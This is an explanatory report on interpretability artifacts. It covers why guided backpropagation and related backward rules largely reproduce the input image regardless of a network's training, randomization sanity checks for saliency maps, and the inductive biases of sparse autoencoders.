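# When an interpretability method's own bias looks like model structure: guided backpropagation and sparse autoencoders

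## What an artifact is, and how saliency maps and sparse autoencoders work

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, which are called weights. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights, far too many to read one by one, so researchers run data through a network and use a separate method to turn its inner workings into something a person can look at. One such method produces a saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which input pixels mattered for the network's output. Another trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal numbers from a few active units out of many. Saliency maps developed alongside the image classifiers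 of the 2010s, while sparse autoencoders became a common tool for language models from 2023 on.

An artifact is a pattern in a method's output that people read as structure the model learned, although the method or its settings produced it. The output of both saliency methods and sparse autoencoders can look meaningful for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned.

A pattern in a method's output can come from four sources. The first is the trained weights, which is the source researchers hope for. The second is the architecture, which engineers fix before training starts. Architecture alone can do a surprising amount. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which a randomly initialised network, fitted to a single image, could remove noise or fill in missing regions with no other training data. The third source is the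 data. Words that tend to occur together in text will leave correlated traces inside almost any network that processes the text, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) warn about their own sparse autoencoders in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The fourth is the method itself, together with the settings the researcher chose.

Architectures and methods both have an inductive bias, a tendency to produce some kinds of output over others regardless of what the model has learned. Strictly speaking, only patterns from the method and its settings are artifacts, but a pattern from the architecture or the data is just as misleading if a reader attributes it to training. Real output usually mixes patterns from training, the architecture, the data, and the method with its settings.

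### Class scores, gradients and a network with one filter

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a number, called the class score or logit, for each possible class. A higher score for "bird" means stronger support for that label.

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, which are large where the image matches the filter. Later layers repeat the operation on the grids from earlier ones.

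The ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function $\max(z, 0)$, comes between these steps. It passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. On any given image, some ReLUs receive positive inputs and are on, and the rest are off.

The gradient of a class score with respect to the input has one entry per pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Written out, the simplest saliency map is

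$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is the image and $S_c$ the score for class $c$. A computer finds it by backpropagation, working from the score back to the pixels one layer at a time. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation lets the gradient through if the unit was on and blocks it if the unit was off. Guided backpropagation, the first case to come, also sets negative gradients to zero there.

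How much does such a map reveal about the weights? In a linear model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is simply $(w_1, w_2)$. It reports the weights and nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues then work through a case that is barely more complicated: a single 3×3 filter $w$, a ReLU at every position, and an output that sums all the results. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km},$$

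where $a$ is 1 for a ReLU that was on and 0 for one that was off. In an evenly lit part of the picture, all the neighbouring ReLUs are in the same state, so the gradient takes the same value from pixel to pixel: the sum of the nine weights if the ReLUs are on, zero if they are off. Where brightness jumps, some are on and some are off, and the gradient takes another value. The map therefore shows the edges of the image. It does so for a random filter as well, because the argument uses only the fact that the network slides one filter across the picture and cuts off negative values. A viewer who saw the outline of a bird in such a map, and concluded that the network had learned about birds, would be crediting training with the work of the architecture.

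### Activations, directions and superposition

Sparse autoencoders work on activations, the numbers that a network's units (neurons) output as it processes an input. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) produces a list of activations at every layer. This list can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Bricken and colleagues used a deliberately small language model, and the layer they studied had 512 units, so each token gave them a vector of 512 numbers.

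It would be convenient if each neuron corresponded to one concept. In this model many did not. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues looked for concepts in directions instead, meaning fixed patterns of activity across many neurons. On this view an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

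where each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ says how strongly it is present on this token, and $b$ is a constant offset. Their Arabic-script direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 different neurons, and a researcher who went through the neurons one at a time would in practice never have noticed it.

Networks are usually thought to spread concepts across neurons like this because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly, but if each concept is rare, the interference stays tolerable because few concepts are present at once.

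Superposition is contested. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the field misread its founding examples, and that the late layers of a well-known image model looked tangled because of architectural problems and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. If Cammarata is right about language models too, a sparse autoencoder untangles something that was not very tangled, and its output needs more justification than most users give. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks consist of such directions or whether the directions are a convenient description after the fact.

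Papers often use "feature" for two different things. In this report, a true feature is a direction that the model uses, or one that researchers built into synthetic data. A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder. The two need separate names because the question is whether latents match true features.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder reads an activation vector and decides which latents fire and how strongly:

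$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

The decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d.$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are weight matrices and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are offsets. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that one latent adds when it fires, and researchers call the set of columns a dictionary. The number of latents is the dictionary size, or width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer, using 8 billion activation vectors.

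Recovering 131,072 values from 512 numbers is hopeless in general. It becomes possible only if nearly all of the values are zero, and the training loss pushes them that way:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{mean over } x \text{ of } \;\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the strengths of all active latents, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Bricken and colleagues fix each decoder direction at length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could make the penalty small by pairing tiny latent values with very long directions. Researchers usually measure the resulting sparsity with L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0 but increases the reconstruction error.

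This loss does not measure whether the latents match true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular underlying structure needs a separate test. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would show whether their autoencoder was working, as test loss does for an ordinary network, but found none. They relied instead on several signs, including their own reading of the latents. They deliberately chose such a simple encoder because a more powerful algorithm might find directions that the language model itself cannot use.

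The penalty makes latent values smaller than the true feature strengths. Suppose that an activation vector, after the offset is subtracted, consists of one true feature with strength $a$, and that one latent points in exactly the right direction. The loss for a latent value $f$ is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.8, and any feature weaker than 0.2 does not show up at all. This shortfall comes from the penalty, not the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues list this shrinkage as a known drawback and describe several designs that enforce sparsity by other means.

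TopK autoencoders drop the penalty on strengths and keep only the $k$ strongest latents on each input, which fixes the number directly. The researcher now chooses $k$ where before the choice was $\lambda$, and a full stop gets the same allowance as a dense line of code. A variant called BatchTopK shares one allowance across a whole batch of inputs, so some can use more than others. JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a learned threshold $\theta$:

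$$\sigma(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.4 becomes zero and a value of 0.6 stays 0.6. Training still has to discourage latents from firing, typically by penalising the number that are active. All these designs build in some assumption about how many latents should be active for an input.

At the end of 2026, researchers use sparse dictionaries to debug and monitor models. OpenAI has compared latents on misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts to find which ones are associated with the misaligned behaviour. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) use latents to label the topic of each token as a model writes. They note that detectors built on latents have flagged personal data in production at Rakuten, but they also cite three studies in which latents were no consistent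 improvement over simpler tools or did worse. Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced *Towards Monosemanticity*, has moved away from its aim of decomposing networks completely into interpretable components. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Two warning signs, and the null model

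A heatmap or a list of latents doesn't show whether its patterns come from the model or from the interpretability method. A reader should suspect an artifact if the output stays the same when the learned model is removed, or if it changes when only an arbitrary setting of the method, such as the dictionary size, is changed.

Checking for the first requires a null model, a comparison case with the learned structure removed. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers check what a procedure produces when there is nothing to find before they interpret its results. The most common null model is a network with the same architecture but random weights. This removes one of the four sources and keeps the architecture, the data and the method, so any result that remains must come from those three.

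Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their language model, which keeps the overall spread of weights but destroys their arrangement. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled network and computed an auto-interpretability score for its latents, which measures how well a language model can predict where a latent fires from a written description of it. The median score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one. However, many of the shuffled network's latents fired on only one particular token, which made them easy to describe. Among the remaining latents, the trained network scored better, and the shuffled network did about as well as ordinary mixed neurons. The median score did not reflect this difference. The result is therefore strong evidence against using the median score to show learned structure, but much weaker evidence against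 the latents themselves.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that persists after the learned weights are removed may still be useful to someone who wants to understand the architecture. A method whose output does change can still introduce artifacts. The shrinkage worked out above would distort the latents of both a trained network and a random one, even if the two sets of latents had nothing else in common.

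A result that changes with a method's settings is just as ambiguous. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096, they found three latents for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) instead of one. The number of latents might simply be a product of the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues instead think that the small dictionary gives a summary and the larger one gives more detail, and that both are informative about the model.

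Evidence from outside the method helps more. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on their effect on the rest of the network, so that effect can serve as an independent check. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic-script latent to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse, which a by-product of the data or the method would not be expected to cause. But this kind of check can also mislead, as Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate with an earlier experiment. Researchers edited a direction that combined two parts, one that tracked a concept but had no influence on the output, and one that could influence the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the model's answer through a route that the model had not been using.

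For these reasons, specialists can disagree about a single pattern. In some of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a large group of latents that almost never fired and made no sense, which they judged to be an artifact of autoencoder training. Neel Nanda, whose comments appear alongside the paper, replicated the work on another small model and found a similar group in which nearly all the latents shared one encoder direction. The same direction appeared when Nanda changed the random seed, and Nanda took this as a sign of something true about the model. It could be, but a stable bias in the training procedure would also produce the same direction with every seed.

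## Why guided backpropagation reproduces the input image

Saliency maps made from the plain gradient are noisy. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew such maps for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The bright pixels clustered around the object closely enough to help locate it, but they looked more like speckle than a bird or a dog. Two methods from the same period produced much cleaner maps by changing how the gradient passes back through a ReLU.

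### Three ways back through a ReLU

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) adapted the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, to look inside trained classifiers. Zeiler and other co-workers had proposed it in 2011 as a way to learn from images without labels. The DeconvNet starts from one active unit deep in the classifier, sets the rest of that layer to zero, and runs the layers in reverse until it reaches the pixels. Many classifiers contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. The DeconvNet puts each value back where the maximum occurred in the forward pass, using recorded positions called switches. At each ReLU it sets negative values to zero, because Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be negative either.

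The pictures showed dogs' faces and birds' legs. Zeiler and Fergus used them to find flaws in the first two layers of the leading classifier of the time, then redesigned those layers and improved accuracy. They also slid a grey square across photographs and found that a unit's activity dropped when the square hid the region shown in the unit's picture. This was some evidence that the pictures showed the right region, but the test couldn't check the details inside it, since a plain crop of the photograph would also have passed.

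*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation to look inside a network that had no pooling layers and therefore no switches. The DeconvNet had produced no sharp, recognisable structure for that network's higher layers. Guided backpropagation combines the DeconvNet's rule with that of the ordinary gradient.

Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU when the network processed the image, and $R$ the gradient that arrives from the layer above on the way back. The three methods pass down

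$$T_{\text{plain}} = \mathbb{1}[z>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{Deconv}} = \mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbb{1}[z>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. With some numbers:

| Input to the ReLU ($z$) | Gradient from above ($R$) | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
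| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At convolution and pooling layers the methods do the same thing, as Simonyan and colleagues showed for the gradient and the DeconvNet.

Springenberg and colleagues also removed negative gradients because these belong to neurons that lower the activity of the unit under study. They expected this to leave only the parts of the image that raise the unit's activity. The results were sharper than those of either older method, and they stayed sharp with or without switches. But the evidence for the method was almost entirely visual. For the top layers, the figures show only the map of the most active unit for each photograph, so readers could not compare it with the map for a different class.

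In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much the visualization depends on the chosen unit. They kept the record of the forward pass fixed (which ReLUs were on and where the max-pooling maxima were) and replaced the most active unit first with a random unit, then with a random mixture of all units. For deep layers, the visualization hardly changed, so the forward-pass record determined most of it. They also found that image edges appeared only if the method set negative values to zero during the backward pass.

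### The proof for a random network

Nie, Zhang and Patel explained why guided backpropagation reproduces the input image in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018). They began with a null model, a three-layer network with random weights. The layers are the image, a convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer (every unit connects to every unit in the layer below) that produces the class scores.

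Divide the image into overlapping patches $y_1, \dots, y_J$, each the size of a filter. The score for one class is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} v_{ij}\,\max(w_i\cdot y_j,\,0),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_N$ are the filters and $v_{ij}$ is the output weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to this class. Every entry of every $w$ and $v$ is an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

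On the way back, the gradient that reaches each ReLU is simply $v_{ij}$. The method then multiplies the filter $w_i$ by whatever survives the ReLU and adds the result to the map at the position of patch $j$. For guided backpropagation, the total at that position is

$$G_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_{ij},0)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\;w_i.$$

If there are many filters, this sum is close to $N$ times the average term. The output weights are independent of the filters, so the average term is the product of two simpler averages.

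The first is the average of the output weights after clipping, which sets the negative half to zero and leaves the positive half unchanged. This average is therefore positive and equals $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4c$.

The second is the average of the filters that fire, counting the others as zero. A filter fires on a patch if $w_i \cdot y_j > 0$, which means that it points to the same side as the patch. Random filters point in all directions equally, so those that fire fill exactly half of the space, centred on the direction of the patch. For each one that leans to one side of the patch there is another that leans to the other side, and these sideways parts cancel. The parts along the patch are all positive and do not cancel. What is left is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$ times $y_j/\lVert y_j\rVert$, the patch divided by its own length. Multiplying the two averages gives

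$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{guided term}\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

So each position in the map receives a copy of the patch that was there, and the overlapping copies add up to the image. The class affects the result only through the output weights. Clipping gives those the same positive mean for every class, so every class gets the same picture apart from noise. (The appendix by Nie and colleagues has $2c^2/\pi$ in place of $c^2/2\pi$. That figure is four times as large because it averages only over the quarter of the terms that survive both cuts. The constant disappears when the map is rescaled for display.)

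The plain gradient and the DeconvNet lack this property. The plain gradient keeps the negative output weights, which cancel the positive ones on average, so the mean term is zero. The DeconvNet clips the output weights but includes every filter, whether it fired or not, and the filters average to zero. In this small network, its output does not depend on the image. In both cases, only random fluctuation remains, which Nie and colleagues prove is approximately Gaussian.

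The weights don't have to be Gaussian. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves a similar result for any zero-mean weights that favour no direction over another. The paper tests this on VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 layers of weights. Weights spread evenly around a ring reproduced the image about as well as Gaussian ones. Drawing each weight uniformly from −1 to 1, which favours some directions, gave a clearly worse copy with distorted colours.

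### A patch with two pixels

Take a patch with the two pixel values (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let $c = 1$. The filter (1, 0.5) fires on this patch because its product with the patch is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1$. It contributes (0.7, 0.35) if its output weight is 0.7 and nothing if the weight is −0.7. The filter (−1, 0.5) contributes nothing whatever its output weight, because its product with the patch is −0.2.

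A single contribution such as (0.7, 0.35) does not look like the patch, but the average over many filters is the patch times $1/2\pi \approx 0.159$. This average is (0.095, 0.127), which has the same 3 to 4 ratio as the patch.

With 256 filters, the noise in that average is low enough that the patch is easy to make out. Clipping halves the mean square of the output weights, and dropping the silent filters halves the mean square of each filter entry, so each coordinate of a term has a mean square of 1/4. Subtracting the squared means leaves variances of 0.241 and 0.234, or standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.48. Averaging over 256 filters divides these by 16, which gives noise of 0.031 and 0.030. With 8 filters the noise would be about 0.17 per coordinate, more than the signal. The plain gradient and the DeconvNet have a mean of (0, 0) and noise of 0.044 at 256 filters, so the patch isn't visible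 in either.

If the patch is ten times dimmer, (0.06, 0.08), the same filters fire, because firing depends only on the patch's direction, and the average is again (0.095, 0.127). Guided backpropagation therefore returns every patch at the same strength, regardless of its brightness. The map is an exact copy of the image only if all patches have the same length, which Nie and colleagues assume in the last step of their proof, where they also ignore the image's borders. In a real photograph, brightness varies from patch to patch, so the map keeps the shapes but loses most of the differences in brightness between regions.

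### Local connections, pooling and depth

Real filters cover more than two pixels. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, each filter covers 7×7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers. The entries of a patch of length 1 are therefore smaller on average than in the two-pixel case, while the noise in each entry stays about the same. With $N$ filters and $p$ entries per patch, the signal-to-noise ratio in one entry is roughly $0.32\sqrt{N/p}$, so a recognisable copy needs many filters relative to the size of the patch.

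Local connections matter because a convolutional filter covers only a small patch, so a few hundred filters are enough to reproduce the image. A unit in a fully connected network takes in the whole image, which is 150,528 numbers for a 224×224 colour photograph, so many more units would be needed. Nie and colleagues gave the same photograph of a tabby cat to a random convolutional network with 256 filters and a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, and drew all three kinds of map for each. Only the guided backpropagation map from the convolutional network showed a cat.

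They then varied the sizes. A convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better picture than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units, even though they had shrunk the image for the latter to 64×64 pixels. The formula above does not explain this by itself, since the fully connected network has more units per input number (5.7 against 0.44). But the convolutional network's filters overlap. They move two pixels at a time, so a typical pixel lies in about 12 patches, each with its own output weights, and some of the noise averages out. By this rough count the two networks are about equal. The rest of the difference may be due to the size of the pictures, because the eye also averages over neighbouring pixels and the convolutional picture has 12 times as many.

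Max-pooling explains why the DeconvNet worked for Zeiler and Fergus and failed for Springenberg and colleagues. Activations after a ReLU are zero or positive, so the largest value in a pooling window usually comes from a filter that fired. The DeconvNet sends the signal back only to the position of that maximum, so in effect it selects the filters that fired, which its ReLU rule does not do. Together, this selection and the ReLU rule make it copy the image, as guided backpropagation does. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to their random network, the DeconvNet's output changed from noise to a recognisable cat. The copy is never perfect, however many filters there are, because the switch that records the maximum's position still points somewhere when every value in a window is zero, and keeps only one filter when two fired. Nie and colleagues suggest that these imperfections cause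 the odd texture in DeconvNet pictures.

To extend the proof to real classifiers, which have many more layers, Nie and colleagues treat the signal that arrives at the first layer of ReLUs as another set of independent Gaussian numbers. Zheng and colleagues point out that this independence fails in a deep network, because a signal that has been through one guided layer already resembles the activations there. But they also prove that, if the filters in a layer are perpendicular to each other and equally long, a signal that matches the activations yields a closer copy of the layer's input than an independent random signal does. The filters of a random VGG-16 nearly meet those conditions. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet both reproduced the cat in fine detail from a random VGG-16, while the plain gradient gave noise.

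### What training changes

In a trained network, the filters no longer point in all directions, and most first-layer filters become edge detectors. These respond when brightness changes across the patch and give a value near zero when it does not. A patch of clear sky activates few of them, so guided backpropagation returns little or nothing for it. A patch with an edge activates the filters that resemble the edge, and their sum looks like the edge. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, since no signal returns to the pixels of a patch that activates nothing higher up. The result is a copy of the image with parts missing, which Nie and colleagues call partial image recovery, and it looks like a careful outline drawing of the object.

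Nie and colleagues argue that the outline is the same for every class because every unit in the first fully connected layer sends back almost the same filtered picture. They infer this from two units picked at random in a trained VGG-16, whose incoming weights had nearly identical histograms. The map for any class is then a weighted sum of nearly identical pictures, so the weights mainly change its scale, which rescaling removes.

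This step is much weaker than the theorem. A histogram doesn't record which input each weight applies to, so two units with identical histograms can put their large weights on completely different inputs. For trained networks, the claim depends on experiments.

In one of those experiments, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they extended the trained part from the first convolutional layer to the fifth convolutional block, more of the background disappeared from the guided map. The map barely changed when they also loaded trained weights into the remaining layers, including all the fully connected layers, which turn visual features into a choice of class.

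They also did the reverse and randomised a single layer of a fully trained network. Randomising the first layer blurred the map. Randomising a layer in the third block gave a clean map that kept much of the background, and randomising one in the fifth block gave a clean map with no background. So a guided map depends on what the network learned, mainly in its early layers. The paper's phrase "nothing but (partial) image recovery" is fair only if the word "partial" is emphasised. Researchers disagree about how much a method's output should change when weights are randomised.

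Zheng and colleagues interpret the map more favorably, as showing the input information that reaches the higher layers. They rescaled guided maps and fed them, instead of the original images, to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The evidence for the chosen class stayed about the same for some images and changed a lot for others. The network had been more accurate on the first group. Guided maps therefore contain some information about how a network processes an image, but that information doesn't explain why the score for a class such as "bird" was high.

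### Maps for two classes

Nie and colleagues measured class sensitivity. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they chose two classes at random, made a map for each class, and computed the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or the DeconvNet, in both a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights.

The measurement is good evidence that guided maps do not depend on the class, but it does not show that the plain gradient highlights the right pixels. The random network has not learned any classes, so a large distance between its plain-gradient maps only means that their noise patterns differ. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pictures by eye and thought that in deep layers even plain-gradient maps changed little with the chosen unit. Both findings could be correct if the bright region stays on the object while the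 speckle inside it changes.

Nie and colleagues also tested an adversarial example. They made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda, designed to mislead VGG-16, and the network labelled it "busby" (a tall fur hat). The plain-gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, as expected if they copy the input, since the pixels had hardly changed. This was a single image, but the result fits the measurements on the 10,000 images.

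The problem is easiest to see in photographs with two objects, because the correct maps for the two classes should differ. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) compares several methods on a picture of a bull mastiff and a tiger cat, and guided backpropagation highlights nearly the same details for both classes. Most pictures in the standard datasets show one kind of object, which may be why the problem went largely unnoticed for years.

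Some class information survives in guided backpropagation maps, so the maps for different classes are nearly the same but not identical. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) identifies this class-discriminative information and proposes a way to enhance it. A person looking at one ordinary guided map will not see it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, uses guided backpropagation as its example of a modified backward rule that fails sanity checks.

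### Other backward rules and the shrinking cone

Several other methods also replace the gradient with a modified signal, usually called relevance. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that most of these methods also ignore the later layers of a network, many of them for a different reason than the one Nie and colleagues identified.

Their main example is the $z^+$ rule. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop both use it, as does a popular version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Each upper unit $j$ distributes its relevance $R_j$ among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions:

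$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(w_{ji}h_i,\,0)}{\sum_k \max(w_{jk}h_k,\,0)}\,R_j,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of lower unit $i$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight from it to unit $j$. For a given image, each layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix without negative entries. The whole map is a product $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r$, in which only the starting vector $r$ depends on the chosen class.

Products of such matrices lose information quickly. Suppose that every layer has the matrix

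$$Z = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and that the two classes start from (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one layer their relevance vectors are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), which are 37 degrees apart. After two layers the angle is 13 degrees. After three, the vectors are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), only 4 degrees apart, and the two heatmaps would look alike.

The same thing happens in general because each multiplication replaces the columns of the product with mixtures of the old columns, and the mixtures have no negative coefficients. Such mixtures always lie inside the cone that the old columns span, so the cone can only shrink. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^{T}$, provided that the matrices settle towards a limit that has no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. For any starting vector $v$,

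$$(c\gamma^{T})\,v = (\gamma\cdot v)\,c,$$

which always lies along $c$. The later layers can then change only the strength and sign of the map, and heatmaps are normalised before display anyway.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of this process matters. In a simulation with matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, the cone closed exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications its width was too small for the computer to represent. Convolutional layers slow the process because their connections are local, so relevance vectors become alike within each image location sooner than across the whole image. Even so, when Sixt and colleagues sent two random relevance vectors back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another common classifier, the vectors ended up with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for most methods (1 means the same direction). Maps for the correct class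 and for a random one were almost identical on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Methods outside this group scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

The exceptions all keep negative values in the calculation. DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image, lets positive and negative relevance influence each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. The basic LRP rule, which does not separate positive from negative contributions, is equivalent in ordinary ReLU networks to multiplying the gradient by the input, and it does not converge. A version of LRP that gives negative contributions a large weight (5 for positive, 4 for negative) converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

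Guided backpropagation behaves like the converging methods in these tests, but the theorem does not cover it because clipping the backward signal makes each step nonlinear, so no layer has a fixed matrix. Sixt and colleagues defer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues for this case.

Zheng and colleagues object to using two explanations for such similar failures. They argue that all these rules discard negative terms in a way that pulls the signal towards the input. To test the rank-one account, they set most of the weights in the top layers to zero. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights in the same layers had left them largely intact. If later layers had no influence, neither change should have affected the maps. The slower convergence across locations may partly explain the loss. If zeroing the weights leaves relevance in only a few places, the map will have gaps,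 even if the details within each place no longer depend on the class.

A similar problem limits one common fix, which uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a rule weighted towards positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that, with this fix, the later layers of VGG-16 could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but could not bring out different details within a region.

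Some of the missing information may still be present in the backward calculation and be lost only when the calculation is summed into a heatmap. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP as a distribution over paths from the output to the pixels. These distributions differ clearly between trained and randomised networks, even when the heatmaps look alike. The paper also notes that researchers now use attribution methods to steer language models and to find the components responsible for a behaviour, so a misleading backward rule can affect these uses as well as heatmaps.

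## Randomization tests of saliency maps and the dispute over them

The analysis by Nie and colleagues applies to particular backward rules. In the same year, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that work on any saliency method and require no mathematical analysis of it. Each test compares maps from a trained network with maps from a null model. One null model has random weights, and the other was trained on labels that carry no information.

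### Re-initialized weights

The first test replaces trained weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues started at the layer that produces the class scores and worked down towards the pixels, drawing a new map at each stage. This took 17 stages in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier built from blocks of several layers. They repeated the test on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They also ran a variant that randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

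They tested several methods besides the plain gradient and guided backpropagation:

- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value.
- Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a baseline image, usually black, to the real one. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.
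- Grad-CAM adds up the grids of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient, and sets negative totals to zero. This gives a coarse blob, which Guided Grad-CAM multiplies by the guided backpropagation map to add detail.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, one computed with the pixels' signs and one without, which compare the order of the pixels from lowest to highest value. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth compares the directions in which edges run. As a check, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

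Randomizing the network's weights changed the plain gradient map, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps showed no change even when every weight was random. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. The guided map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights, so a radiologist could not learn anything from it about how the trained network reached its estimate.

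Adebayo and colleagues also judged that Grad-CAM passed their tests. When compared by SSIM, however, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals after randomization as guided backpropagation's did, so whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure.

Randomizing one layer at a time gave the same result for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed whichever layer was randomized. Nie and colleagues had earlier seen some of the background return when they randomized single layers of VGG-16. But the object's outline survived in both studies, and the studies used different networks, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

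### Shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on them until training accuracy exceeded 95%. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for a properly trained one, those maps cannot explain how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

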